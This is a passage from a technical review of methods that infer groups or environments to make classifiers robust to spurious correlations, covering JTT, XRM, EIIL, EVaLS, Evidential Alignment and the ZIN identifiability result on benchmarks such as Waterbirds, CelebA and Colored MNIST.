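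Kumar's results support the view that upweighting still helps when some ordinary images are flagged by mistake. Blurring flagged 462 images, about twice the true number of conflicting images (240), and only 169 of those flagged were conflicting. Kumar then retrained the network with equal total weight on the flagged and unflagged images of each class. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when using the true groups. Kumar concludes that flagging an ordinary image does far less damage than missing a conflicting one.

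However, the extra images seem to do some harm. From Kumar's counts, 34% of flagged landbirds and 51% of flagged waterbirds had mismatched backgrounds. After reweighting, images with mismatched backgrounds made up about 18% of the weight among landbirds and 26% among waterbirds, whereas the true groups would give 50% for both. Waterbirds, whose flagged set was less diluted, also benefited more. Accuracy for waterbirds on land rose 23.5 points over ERM, compared with 28.5 using the true groups, while accuracy for landbirds on water rose only 3.2 points, compared with 11.9. These results come from a single run on one dataset, so the difference between the groups could partly be noise.

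Too much upweighting can also teach a network to predict the opposite of what colour indicates. In the Colored MNIST experiments of Creager and colleagues, LfF with its default setting learned this rule. Its accuracy was 15.0% in training but 90.0% at test, where the correlation between colour and label reverses. The digit alone allows only 75%. By calculation, this becomes the best single rule once images whose colour conflicts with their label weigh more than 17 times as much as the others. An invariance penalty would discourage the rule, because it still depends on colour.

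### Do more precise groups help?

A comparison of three sets of Waterbirds images suggests that upweighting exactly the conflicting images does not give the best result, and therefore that precision is not all that matters. The figures for JTT's error set are estimates from the group shares in the previous sections.

| Images given extra weight | Number | Share that conflict | Share of all conflicting images found | Worst-group accuracy |
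|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the conflicting images (Liu and colleagues) | 240 | 100% | 100% | 75.9% |
| JTT's error set (Liu and colleagues) | about 258 | 46% | 49% | 86.7% |
| Images sensitive to blurring (Kumar) | 462 | 37% | 70% | 80.8% |

The most precise set probably did worst because it left the classes unbalanced, a problem that JTT's error set and Kumar's weighting both reduce. The two papers trained their networks differently, so the last two rows don't fairly compare the two sets. Even so, a set can miss half of the conflicting images and still be useful if it corrects another imbalance.

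Precision appears to matter more than recall when a method uses the inferred groups in Group DRO. After a switch to BiT features on CelebA, GEORGE's best cluster for blond men was much purer but missed more of them, and worst-group accuracy still rose by more than 30 points. Group DRO uses the average loss of each group, so a large majority can hide a minority's errors. If a model misclassifies half of the blond men and 10% of the blond women, a cluster of 14% blond men and 86% blond women has an error rate of only about 16%. The new features changed the other clusters too, so precision may not explain the whole improvement.

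Pezeshki and colleagues gave the same inferred groups to several training methods. With XRM's groups on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 88.1% for Group DRO, 82.0% for sampling the groups equally, and 77.7% for discarding images until the groups were the same size. With the true groups, all three methods scored between 86.5% and 87.3%, so the choice of training method mattered much more when the groups were inferred. None of the three uses an invariance penalty, so these results don't show how such penalties compare with upweighting at a given error rate.

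In Wang and colleagues' ProME paper, a theorem relates the quality of a partition to the worst true group. For a fixed model and K environments, it states that

worst-group risk ≤ average environment risk + √((K − 1) · V) + B·ρ

Here V is the variance of the environments' risks, B is the largest possible loss, and ρ measures how far the true groups are from their closest environments. This distance is 0 if every group has the same distribution as some environment, and close to 1 if a group barely overlaps with any of them.

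Wang and colleagues do not estimate ρ, but the Waterbirds counts give a lower limit. The 56 waterbirds on land can make up at most 2.3% of an environment that contains half the training set, so ρ is at least 0.977. For accuracy, where B is 1, the worst-group accuracy guaranteed by the theorem is then at most 2.3%. Even for an environment containing exactly the 240 conflicting images, ρ would be at least 0.77. ProME's actual accuracy is far higher than the theorem guarantees, so the theorem doesn't explain why its partition works.

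### Mislabelled examples

Wrong labels are the most harmful kind of mistake for upweighting, because the extra weight trains the model on false information. Suppose 5% of the Waterbirds labels are wrong and the reference model uses only the background. It misclassifies correctly labelled images whose background conflicts with the bird (5% × 95% of the data) and mislabelled images whose background matches the bird (95% × 5%). These sets are the same size, so half of the error set is mislabelled, and within the error set the bird's shape predicts the recorded label no better than chance.

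In experiments, even a little noise can hurt performance. *Modeling the Q-Diversity in a Min-max Play Game for Robust Optimization* (2023) reports that JTT did poorly on MultiNLI even when labels were randomly flipped at a low rate. In *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios* (2022), methods that can weight each example separately quickly fell to chance accuracy (50%) in every group as noise increased. A method whose adversary was a trained model also lost accuracy, but much more slowly.

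The adversary in *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) can select only groups that a simple rule describes. A rule based on a few features can pick out waterbirds on land but not examples with randomly flipped labels. Both this method and JTT did reasonably well on Waterbirds and CelebA without added noise, but with it, this method clearly outperformed JTT on both datasets. The restriction assumes that the neglected group is simple to describe, and it requires choosing a definition of "simple".

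EIIL works on Colored MNIST with a quarter of the labels flipped, which is consistent with these results because colour there follows the label after flipping. A model that uses only colour predicts the given label for about 85% of the mislabelled images, the same as for the others. The mislabelled images therefore don't collect in the conflicting environment. Creager and colleagues' noise experiment changes which feature the reference model learns, and it doesn't test whether EIIL tolerates ordinary labelling mistakes.

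Even correct groups don't protect Group DRO from label errors concentrated in one of them. *Focus on the Common Good* (2021) describes a simulation with two groups of 450 examples and a minority group of 100. Flipping 20% of the labels in one large group kept that group's loss the highest, so Group DRO trained only on it and gave no extra weight to the clean minority. An inferred partition that gathers wrong labels into one environment could cause the same problem even if the errors were originally spread across the dataset.

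### Several spurious features and more environments

A partition based on one spurious feature may not stop a model from relying on another. Suppose the background in Waterbirds matches the bird 95% of the time, and a watermark independently matches the bird 90% of the time. If the reference model uses only the background, its errors split the images by whether the background matches the bird, and the watermark still matches 90% of the time in both environments. The watermark therefore satisfies the invariance condition, and the second model can rely on it. Upweighting the errors also leaves the watermark's correlation with the label unchanged. Repeating the inference would make the reference model depend more on the background but would not reveal the watermark.

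There is little experimental evidence on how well an algorithm would handle several unknown spurious features. Creager and colleagues ran a version of Group DRO with true labels on CivilComments, first using two environments, one for comments that mention any of the eight identities and one for the rest. They then tried all 256 combinations of identities and found no significant improvement. However, much of the difficulty on that dataset comes from toxic comments being rare, so the result is only weak evidence on this question.

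The number of environments seems less important than how they differ. KerHRM, for example, did about equally well with two to five clusters. XRM always infers two environments, even on PACS, where three styles remain for training once one is held out. Pezeshki and colleagues compared XRM's environments with the recorded styles and with random environments, using CORAL, which makes features similarly distributed across environments. The table shows accuracy on the hardest held-out style.

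| Environments | Accuracy on the hardest style |
|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 72.6% |
| Random | 71.6% |
| Inferred by XRM | 77.3% |
| Recorded styles | 77.7% |

Inferred environments did almost as well as recorded ones, though the two did not match closely. With photographs held out, XRM put 97% of the art paintings of houses in one environment and all the sketches of houses in the other, but it put every dog in the same environment. Averaged over all four styles, the gains over ERM were smaller than with photographs held out, at about 0.5 points for inferred environments and 1.6 for recorded ones.

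XRM's two environments worked less well on DomainNet, a larger collection with six styles and 345 classes. Average accuracy was 31.7% for ERM, 35.9% with XRM's environments and 42.0% with the recorded ones. Two environments may be too few for so many styles, but XRM's partition also differs from the recorded one in other ways that could explain the gap.

### Tests with known error rates

The cleanest way to isolate the effect of partition errors is to start with the true groups and add mistakes at a known rate. *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (2020) does this for fairness constraints. It randomly moves between 10% and 50% of examples to a different group, then compares training on the noisy groups as they are with two methods that allow for the mistakes. Random mistakes cover only the milder case in the Colored MNIST calculation, whereas a reference model's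 mistakes usually depend on the input and label.

*Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* varies the share of training examples with true group labels, which is about 10% in its main experiments. Accuracy on the minority group rose with this share, both for the paper's adversarial method and for Group DRO with the partial labels. The adversarial method did better at several levels of labelling, but its accuracy levelled off beyond a point that depended on the dataset. Group DRO kept improving until it matched training with all the true labels.

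Another option is to keep the uncertainty in the partition. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023) gives each example a probability of belonging to each group, so an ambiguous image can count partly towards two groups. *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning* (2023) instead weights each environment's IRM loss in proportion to its average assignment confidence. Two environments with confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, for example, would get weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The paper calls some noise in inferred environments inevitable, especially early in training. The weighting helps only if confidence reflects accuracy. A model that has learned the digit instead of colour could assign the images just as confidently but produce the wrong partition.

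## Group labels in the validation set, and attempts to remove them

Every inferred partition depends on settings such as the reference model's stopping point, and most published methods tune those settings on validation data with group labels. Papers often describe these methods as needing no group labels because the training loss doesn't use them. Several newer methods also remove group labels from validation and tune their settings using a substitute for worst-group accuracy.

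### What the validation labels decide

In JTT, Liu and colleagues used worst-group validation accuracy to choose the reference model's stopping time T, the upweighting factor λ, the learning rate, the penalty on large weights and the final model's checkpoint. On Waterbirds, they tried three combinations of learning rate and penalty and three values of T, and trained the final model for up to 300 epochs. That gives up to 2,700 candidate models for each value of λ, and they used the group labels to choose among them all. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (2022) reports that JTT's first stage finds accurate groups only after careful tuning on the group-labelled validation data.

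Group labels in the validation set can improve even ERM, which ignores groups in training. Pezeshki and colleagues selected ERM models by accuracy on either the worst class or the worst true group. Selecting by true group raised worst-group test accuracy from 67.9% to 72.0% on MultiNLI and from 67.2% to 74.0% on CivilComments, but made no difference on Waterbirds, where both rules gave 66.4%. On CivilComments, ERM selected this way did about the same as group DRO trained with the true groups, which scored 73.8%.

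SELF, which LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar proposed in 2023, also uses group labels only to choose its settings. According to *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2024), SELF compares a fully trained network with an early-stopped version of itself and fine-tunes the last layer on the examples where their outputs differ most. The assumption is that a network learns rare groups late, so its predictions for them change most between the two versions. With settings chosen using group labels, SELF reached 91.6% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 83.9% on CelebA.

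Comparisons between papers sometimes don't account for group labels used in validation. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) lists LfF among the methods that use no group labels in training or validation, with 78.0% on Waterbirds and 77.2% on CelebA. But Liu and colleagues obtained these scores by tuning LfF on group-labelled validation data, and LfF does far worse without those labels.

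### Just Train Twice without group labels

Liu and colleagues measured how much the labels contributed by tuning three methods twice on the same validation set, once for average accuracy and once for worst-group accuracy. The table shows worst-group test accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
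|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| LfF | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

All three methods scored below ERM's 72.6% and 47.2% when they were tuned for average accuracy. The comparison slightly favors ERM, because its settings were tuned for worst-group accuracy. Liu and colleagues found that tuning for average accuracy usually selected weaker regularization and longer training. Both changes let JTT's reference model fit the rare groups, which removes them from the error set.

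The drop on Waterbirds may come from how Liu and colleagues average accuracy. Half of the validation images have a mismatched background, so a plain average should reward a model that gets them right. But Liu and colleagues seem to weight their averages to match the training data. Their 97.3% test average for ERM matches its four group accuracies weighted by the training proportions, whereas an unweighted average over the test images would be about 86%. If they weighted the validation average in the same way, mismatched images made up only 5% of the score.

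They also tested how small the labelled set can be. The full validation sets contain 1,199 images for Waterbirds and 19,867 for CelebA. The counts of rare images below are calculated from the full sets, assuming the smaller sets kept the same proportions.

| Share of validation set | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds, worst group | Blond men | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 133 | 86.7% | 182 | 81.1% |
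| 1/5 | 27 | 84.0% | 36 | 81.1% |
| 1/10 | 13 | 86.9% | 18 | 81.1% |
| 1/20 | 7 | 76.0% | 9 | 82.2% |

JTT kept its accuracy with about 120 labelled validation images on Waterbirds and 993 on CelebA. Accuracy dropped only on the smallest Waterbirds validation set, although the paper's caption attributes the drop to CelebA. That Waterbirds set had only seven images of waterbirds on land, so one image changes the group's accuracy by 14 points and the choice between candidate settings becomes partly random. CelebA had almost as few rare images at the smallest size, but JTT was tuned there with only two values of T, so there were fewer candidates to mix up. Scores were identical at the three larger sizes, probably because tuning picked the same settings each time.

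Labelling 120 images was enough on Waterbirds only because the validation set is balanced. With the training set's proportions, 120 images would include one or two waterbirds on land. A team with such data would have to label about 1,100 images to find 13, or know in advance which images to look for.

### Cross-risk minimization

Pezeshki and colleagues designed cross-risk minimization (XRM) to choose its own settings without group labels and to work without early stopping. It works as follows:

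1. Assign each training example at random to one of two networks, called twins. The example is held in for that twin and held out for the other.
2. Train each twin on its own half of the data, with the classes weighted equally.
3. At every step, have each twin predict the labels of the examples it holds out. Change an example's label to the predicted one with a probability that rises with the twin's confidence.
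4. Run the procedure with ten combinations of settings, and keep the twins that end with the largest number of changed labels.
5. Put an example in one environment if either twin misclassifies it, and in the other if both are right.

With K classes and a held-out prediction of confidence p, the probability in step 3 is

(p − 1/K) · K/(K − 1)

With two classes, a twin's prediction replaces the current label with probability 2p − 1, where p is the twin's confidence in that prediction. This probability is 0 for a twin that guesses at random (p = 0.5) and 0.8 for one with 90% confidence. If the prediction agrees with the current label, the label stays the same.

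Suppose twin A trains on an image of a waterbird on land, and twin B, which wasn't trained on that image, assigns a 90% probability to landbird. The label probably changes to landbird, and A then trains on an image whose background and label match. This makes A rely more on the background, and A's predictions then change the labels of similar images in B's half of the data. Pezeshki and colleagues call this an "echo chamber". On Waterbirds, nearly all the changed labels belonged to the two groups with mismatched backgrounds, and the number of changed labels levelled off during training, so XRM doesn't need a precise stopping point.

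JTT's reference model can memorize a waterbird on land and so classify it correctly. Each XRM twin trains on only half of the data, so it cannot memorize the images in the other half. The rule in step 5 therefore counts a mistake by either twin. The rule also applies to validation images, which neither twin has seen, so XRM can divide the validation set too. Pezeshki and colleagues then form one group for each combination of class and environment, train Group DRO on these groups, and choose its settings by accuracy on the worst inferred validation group.

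Step 5 needs the original labels. The short program in the paper overwrites the training labels in step 3 and then checks the twins against the overwritten labels, so code that copies it directly would miss many of the examples it is meant to find.

XRM is also fast, taking about as long as one ERM run. On Waterbirds it took 10 minutes, while a single run of Learning to Split took 20 hours on the same hardware. For most of the image datasets, the main part of the network is pretrained and frozen, which limits how much the twin networks can memorize.

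Pezeshki and colleagues choose the twins by counting changed labels instead of measuring worst-group accuracy. They reason that each changed label is a confident mistake on unseen data, and therefore evidence that the twins rely on a spurious feature. On Waterbirds, the count correlated strongly with the final worst-group accuracy. The setting with the most changes led to 87.3%, and many neighbouring settings did nearly as well.

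But a network can make confident mistakes for other reasons. In the pooled Colored MNIST data, twins would disagree with 15% of the labels if they used only colour and 25% if they used only the digit. Choosing the twins with the most mistakes would therefore favour those that had learned the digit, which would produce the wrong partition. XRM presumably succeeds on this dataset because none of the ten settings yields such twins. The rule depends on every candidate learning the spurious feature first, so that more mistakes indicate a purer reliance on it.

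### XRM on seven datasets

Pezeshki and colleagues compared three sources of groups, class labels alone, human annotations, and XRM, and also used each source to select the final model. Two of the datasets are new here: MetaShift, a collection of 3,499 photographs with two classes, and ImageNetBG, which tests how much image classifiers depend on backgrounds. The table gives worst-group test accuracy, averaged over ten runs. The last column shows the result of discarding images until the inferred groups are the same size.

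| Dataset | Group DRO, classes only | Group DRO, human groups | Group DRO, XRM groups | Subsampling, XRM groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 67.3% | 86.5% | 88.1% | 77.7% |
| CelebA | 68.4% | 88.3% | 89.1% | 81.1% |
| MultiNLI | 68.6% | 73.4% | 72.1% | 72.0% |
| CivilComments | 66.6% | 73.8% | 72.2% | 44.6% |
| Colored MNIST | 9.9% | 10.1% | 69.7% | 65.2% |
| MetaShift | 72.5% | 80.3% | 77.5% | 77.6% |
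| ImageNetBG | 78.3% | 78.2% | 78.2% | 77.2% |
| Average | 61.6% | 70.1% | 78.1% | 70.8% |

Group DRO scores eight points higher on average with groups inferred by XRM than with human-labeled groups, but the whole advantage comes from Colored MNIST. Without that dataset, the averages are about 79.5% with XRM's groups and 80.1% with human-labeled groups.

The human groups fail on Colored MNIST because they combine the label with the dataset's two environments. Colour is a better predictor than digit shape in both environments, so Group DRO learns to use colour and fails at test. XRM's groups separate the images where colour and label agree from those where they disagree, which is the division Group DRO needs. A person who knew that colour was spurious would have drawn the same groups, so the row compares two definitions of a group and provides little evidence about how inference compares with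 human knowledge.

On the other six datasets, XRM nearly matches the results from human annotations without using any group labels in training or validation. It trails by 2.8 points on MetaShift and 1.6 on CivilComments, both more than the variation between runs. ImageNetBG is uninformative because ERM scores 78.4% there and no division of the data makes a difference.

The choice of second stage can matter a lot. On CivilComments, the same inferred groups gave 72.2% with Group DRO but 44.6% with subsampling. Sampling the groups equally without discarding any data also gave 72.2%. Both sampling methods balance the groups, so subsampling probably does worse because it discards most of the comments to match a very small group. Subsampling also did poorly with human-annotated groups on MultiNLI, where it averaged 52.4% with a standard deviation of 25.8 points. A selection rule that avoids group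 labels would have to detect such a collapse, and selection by XRM's own validation groups did not prevent it here.

Pezeshki and colleagues also compared XRM with earlier methods that had no group labels in the validation set. They name JTT as the runner-up, with an average of 58.9% over the four common benchmarks against 80.4% for XRM, but their table also includes BAM (bias amplification) at 79.8%. BAM gives every training example an extra variable that absorbs part of its error, which makes the reference model more biased. Ye and colleagues explain that BAM selects the final model by the smallest difference in accuracy between classes. XRM's main advantage over BAM is on CelebA, where XRM scored 89.1% and BAM 80.1%.

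### Where XRM fails

Pezeshki and colleagues built four versions of Colored MNIST to show when XRM works. In two of them, shape is the invariant feature and colour is spurious, and in the other two the roles are reversed. The second column gives the percentage a model would score if it used only the invariant feature.

| Invariant feature | Its agreement with the label | Spurious feature's agreement in training | ERM, test accuracy | XRM with Group DRO, test accuracy |
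|---|---|---|---|---|
| shape | 75% | 85% | 37% | 71% |
| shape | 85% | 75% | 67% | 82% |
| colour | 75% | 85% | 75% | 40% |
| colour | 85% | 75% | 85% | 57% |

XRM helps whenever shape is the invariant feature and does harm whenever colour is. Which feature is easier to learn matters much more than the strength of the two correlations. XRM improved on ERM even when shape was the better predictor, whereas EIIL's results deteriorated in a similar situation. EIIL's reference model relies on the more reliable feature, while XRM's label changes push the twin networks towards the one that is easier to learn.

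The failures in the last two rows are as large as the gains above them. Where colour is the right feature, using XRM instead of ERM loses 28 to 35 points. Pezeshki and colleagues recommend XRM for problems where the network should ignore whatever it learns fastest, but they concede that one cannot tell from training data alone whether a problem is of this kind. XRM's own validation groups would not reveal that XRM was the wrong choice either, because they come from the same twins.

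Wrong labels are another difficulty. CrossSplit, an earlier method for noisy data, also trains two networks on separate halves of the data. When a network confidently misclassifies an example it wasn't trained on, CrossSplit treats the mistake as a sign that the label is wrong, while XRM treats it as a sign that the example belongs to a neglected group. Pezeshki and colleagues note the similarity, but their experiments on seven datasets do not test how XRM behaves when many labels are wrong.

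### Selecting models by inferred groups

XRM is one of several methods that score models on inferred validation groups. The simplest of them reuse the partition of the training data. GramClust, from *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness* (2022), assigns validation images to the clusters it found in training and selects models by these pseudo-groups. *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (2022) places each validation example in the inferred group with the nearest centre and gives it the weight of training examples with the same label in that group. Both rules assume the training partition was right. If the clusters separate bright images from dark ones, a model that relies on the background will score equally well on all of them.

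A biased network's predictions can also stand in for the missing attribute. *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (2023) divides the validation data by true label y and biased prediction b, then averages the accuracy of the candidate model f over all the combinations:

score(f) = (1/K²) · Σ over y and b of the accuracy of f on examples with label y and biased prediction b

On Waterbirds, if a biased network used only the background, combining its predictions with the labels would reproduce the four true groups exactly. The cell of images labelled waterbird but predicted landbird would contain the waterbirds on land. If the network had also learned something about birds, this cell would lose some of those images and gain waterbirds that are merely hard to recognise. With few classes, taking the minimum over the cells worked better than taking the average.

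Ghaznavi and colleagues use EIIL for selection instead of training. Their method, EVaLS, starts from an ordinary trained network, freezes everything but the last layer, and randomly splits the validation set in half. It then retrains the last layer on the k highest-loss and k lowest-loss examples of each class in one half. High-loss examples come mostly from rare groups and low-loss examples from common ones, so the mixture is more balanced than the original data. Ghaznavi and colleagues prove that some pair of cutoffs balances the groups exactly, under certain assumptions about how the network's outputs are distributed. The proof doesn't give the cutoffs, so they choose k by validation.

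For this they apply EIIL to the other half, which produces two environments. They divide each environment by class and keep the model with the highest accuracy on the worst of the four resulting sets. They also ran EVaLS-GL, which is identical except that it selects by the true groups. UrbanCars is an image dataset with two spurious attributes.

| Method | Group labels for selection | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars |
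|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 66.4% | 47.4% | 18.7% |
| EVaLS | no | 88.4% | 85.3% | 82.1% |
| EVaLS-GL | yes | 89.4% | 84.6% | 83.5% |

This is the cleanest evidence that inferred environments can replace group labels in selection, because only the selection rule differs between the last two rows. The differences are at most 1.4 points and lie within the variation between runs. The inferred environments were far from accurate. Ghaznavi and colleagues found that the rare group's share of a class differed between its two environments by an average of 28.7 percentage points, where a perfect split would give 100. A rough division is apparently enough to rank candidate models, even though training on one can lower the score by ten points or more.

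Ghaznavi and colleagues did not apply EVaLS to CivilComments or MultiNLI. On those datasets, the rare group's share differed by only 0.8 to 1.9 points between the environments they examined, so performance on the worst environment is almost useless for estimating performance on the worst group. They explain that the attributes there predict the label only weakly and have little effect on the network's outputs, and they restrict the method to datasets with a strong spurious correlation. But they computed the differences from true group labels, so someone without those labels would need another way to decide whether the method applies.

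Selecting models with group labels for only one spurious attribute can work worse than selecting them without group labels. Ghaznavi and colleagues built a dataset in which each image has a CIFAR-10 photograph on top, which determines the label, and a red or green digit or item of clothing below. Both the colour and the kind of object below are spurious, but the group labels cover only the kind of object. On groups defined by both attributes, EVaLS without group labels did better than EVaLS-GL, which uses them for selection. Retraining the last layer on data balanced by the labelled groups did worse than either, and the gap grew as the correlation between colour and label became stronger. Selecting models with these group labels favours those that ignore the kind of object, even if they rely on colour.

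### Evidential Alignment

Ye and colleagues select models by accuracy on the worst class, which requires only class labels. The rule assumes that a model that neglects a group will also do badly on that group's class. The connection can be weak when the group is small. Liu and colleagues report that ERM on CelebA classified 47.2% of blond men and 89.1% of blond women correctly. Weighted by the groups' proportions in the validation set, these figures imply an accuracy of about 87% on the blond class, which hides the low accuracy on blond men. Raising accuracy on blond men by 30 points would raise the class's accuracy by less than two points.

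Their method, Evidential Alignment, retrains the last layer of an ERM network in two stages. In the first stage, the layer learns to output an amount of evidence eₖ ≥ 0 for each class, from which it computes the class probabilities and an overall uncertainty u:

αₖ = eₖ + 1,  S = Σₖ αₖ,  probability of class k = αₖ / S,  u = K / S

With no evidence for any of the K classes, the probabilities are equal and u is 1. u falls towards 0 as evidence accumulates. The training loss combines the usual penalty for wrong predictions with a penalty that discourages strong evidence. This second penalty increases gradually during training.

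In the second stage, the method retrains the last layer with weighted cross-entropy. Correctly classified examples have weight 1 and misclassified ones have weight u. Examples are drawn evenly from the classes, and a penalty keeps the new layer close to the old one. Ye and colleagues describe this as upweighting uncertain mistakes. But u can never exceed 1, because each αₖ is at least 1 and so S is at least K. If a two-class model has evidence of 8 for the wrong class and 0 for the right one, S is 10 and u is 0.2, so the mistake counts one fifth as much as a correct prediction. As printed, the formula gives uncertain mistakes more weight than confident ones, but never gives a mistake more weight than a correctly classified example, whereas JTT gives mistakes the larger weight.

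The gain may therefore come largely from the retraining data, which is half of the validation set. On Waterbirds, sampling the classes equally balances all four groups, because Sagawa and colleagues had already balanced the backgrounds of the validation images. Worst-group accuracy also rose with the number of these balanced images used, from 83.0% with a tenth of the validation set to 89.7% with a fifth and 92.2% with half.

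CelebA is a better test, because blond men are as rare in its validation set as in training. The table compares Evidential Alignment with other methods that use no group labels before testing, on CelebA and other datasets.

| Method | Selection rule | Retrains on validation images | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRM with Group DRO | worst inferred group | no | 88.1% | 89.1% | 72.1% | 72.2% |
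| BAM | smallest gap between classes | no | 89.1% | 80.1% | 70.8% | 79.3% |
| EVaLS | worst EIIL environment | yes | 88.4% | 85.3% | not applied | not applied |
| Evidential Alignment | worst class | yes | 92.2% | 84.4% | 74.5% | 80.2% |

All four score far above JTT without group labels, which scored 71.2% on Waterbirds and 48.3% on CelebA. The CivilComments column probably mixes two kinds of score. Ye and colleagues list four groups, defined by the label and whether a comment mentions any identity, whereas Liu and colleagues use 16. SELF scored 79.1% in the comparison by Ye and colleagues but 66.0% in the one by Ghaznavi and colleagues, which suggests that using the broader groups raises scores by more than ten points. The difference in group definitions could therefore explain the entire eight-point gap between XRM and Evidential Alignment.

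### True groups still score the test

Every accuracy in these comparisons comes from test data that people divided into groups. For XRM, Pezeshki and colleagues state that they report accuracy on the worst human-annotated group, whatever the source of the training and validation groups. Group labels also influence the design of the rules. The case for counting changed labels rests partly on the count's correlation with worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, which can't be computed without group labels. On a dataset without annotations, XRM still produces a count and EVaLS still produces a worst-environment accuracy, but neither number estimates accuracy on the worst group.

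Even with labels, the rarest groups provide little test data. CelebA's test set contains 180 blond men, so an accuracy of 85% on that group has a standard error of about 2.7 points, in addition to the variation between training runs that papers usually report. The problem is worse on CheXpert. Ye and colleagues report 73.6% for Evidential Alignment, 72.4% for AFR and 60.4% for JTT, with groups defined by diagnosis, race and sex. The test set has only 54 patients without a finding, split across six combinations of race and sex. These groups average nine patients each, so a single patient can change a group's accuracy by 11 points.

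## What inputs and labels alone cannot identify

XRM failed whenever colour was the feature to keep, and Pezeshki and colleagues concede that training data alone cannot show whether it is. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves that this limit applies to every method that uses only pooled inputs and labels. To infer useful environments, a method needs either an assumption or some information beyond these.

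### One dataset, two causal stories

Lin and colleagues define the invariant features as the direct causes of the label, because the label's relation to its causes survives changes elsewhere in the system. Their counterexample has a label Y and two features, X₁ and X₂, each equal to 0 or 1. In Colored MNIST, X₁ would be the digit's shape and X₂ its colour. Two processes could have generated the data, each with two environments of equal size:

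1. Shape is invariant. The label equals X₁ 75% of the time. X₂ then equals the label 80% of the time in the first environment and 90% in the second. Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST this way.
2. Colour is invariant. The label equals X₂ 85% of the time. X₁ then equals the label 80% of the time in the first environment and 70% in the second.

In both processes, the two features are independent given the label, so the probability of each combination is the product of the two features' probabilities given the label. For example, in the first environment of process 1, both features agree with the label with probability 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60. The other values are calculated the same way.

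| Features that agree with the label | Process 1, both environments | Process 2, both environments | Average for either process |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.600 and 0.675 | 0.680 and 0.595 | 0.6375 |
| only X₁ | 0.150 and 0.075 | 0.120 and 0.105 | 0.1125 |
| only X₂ | 0.200 and 0.225 | 0.170 and 0.255 | 0.2125 |
| neither | 0.050 and 0.025 | 0.030 and 0.045 | 0.0375 |

The four environments all differ, but pooling the two environments within each process gives the same distribution, so collecting more pooled data would not distinguish the processes. Knowing which environment each example came from would distinguish them, because shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in both environments of process 1 but 80% and 70% of the time in the two environments of process 2.

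The pooled data can also be split so that either shape or colour looks invariant. The agreement split, which divides the examples by whether colour matches the label, makes shape look invariant. Dividing them by whether shape matches the label makes colour look invariant instead, because colour is right 85% of the time in both halves.

### What the theorem covers

Theorem 1 in the ZIN paper generalizes the example. For any pooled distribution of inputs and labels, another process produces exactly the same distribution but has different invariant features, at least one of which is spurious in the true process. The proof relies on the fact that one can factor a joint distribution in any order. With one invariant feature Xᵥ and one spurious feature Xₛ,

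P(Xᵥ, Xₛ, Y) = P(Xₛ) · P(Y | Xₛ) · P(Xᵥ | Y, Xₛ)

The right-hand side describes a process that draws the spurious feature Xₛ first, then the label, and then the invariant feature Xᵥ, with Xₛ causing the label. The proof constructs only the pooled distribution, but it is easy to split into two environments using the random number that picks Xᵥ in the last step. One environment can contain the examples with low numbers and the other those with high numbers. The label then has the same relation to Xₛ in both environments, but its relation to Xᵥ differs.

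The theorem allows an algorithm to succeed under one of the two processes. For example, an algorithm that always picks shape is right whenever shape is invariant. But no algorithm can be right under both, so success under one depends on an inductive bias, a built-in preference for one answer. Lin and colleagues list the biases of earlier methods and ask researchers to discuss such assumptions more openly. EIIL, LfF and JTT assume that the reference model relies on the spurious feature, and HRM assumes that spurious features differ more between clusters than causal ones do.

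The theorem also doesn't apply to goals that the pooled data already define. CVaR DRO's objective, for example, is the same whichever feature causes the label. The theorem allows processes of any form, so assumptions about the causal structure can sometimes rule out the alternative.

### Colored MNIST with the roles reversed

Lin and colleagues tested this with a second dataset, MCOLOR, which follows process 2. MCOLOR has the same mixture of shapes, colours and labels as Colored MNIST, but colour is invariant and shape is spurious. In both test sets, the spurious feature agrees with the label only 10% of the time. Only IRM received the true environments.

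| Method | Colored MNIST, training | Colored MNIST, test | MCOLOR, training | MCOLOR, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 86.4% | 14.5% | 86.3% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | 72.5% | 67.2% | 74.0% | 17.8% |
| LfF | 76.7% | 21.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| IRM | 71.4% | 66.4% | 84.9% | 84.7% |
| ERM on the invariant feature only | 75.2% | 72.1% | 85.0% | 85.0% |

EIIL's results reverse between Colored MNIST and MCOLOR because its reference model relies on colour, the better predictor, in both datasets. The second model therefore learns shape. This is correct for Colored MNIST, where shape is the invariant feature, but on MCOLOR it discards colour, which is invariant, and keeps shape, which usually predicts the wrong label at test. ERM does well on MCOLOR only because the stronger predictor happens to be the invariant one.

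The training accuracies also fit the theorem. For ERM, EIIL and LfF, training accuracy differs by at most 1.5 points between the two datasets, as expected of methods that cannot distinguish them. IRM's differs by 13.5 points because it uses environment labels, which identify the stable feature.

### Environments from an auxiliary variable

Lin and colleagues propose giving the algorithm an auxiliary variable Z, such as the time or place of a recording. In their method, also called ZIN, a function ρ reads Z and outputs the probability that an example belongs to each of K environments. Two examples with the same Z get the same probabilities, whatever their inputs and labels. The objective is

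minimize over ω and Φ, maximize over ρ and ω₁, …, ω_K: R(ω, Φ) + λ · Σₖ [ Rₖ(ω, Φ) − Rₖ(ωₖ, Φ) ]

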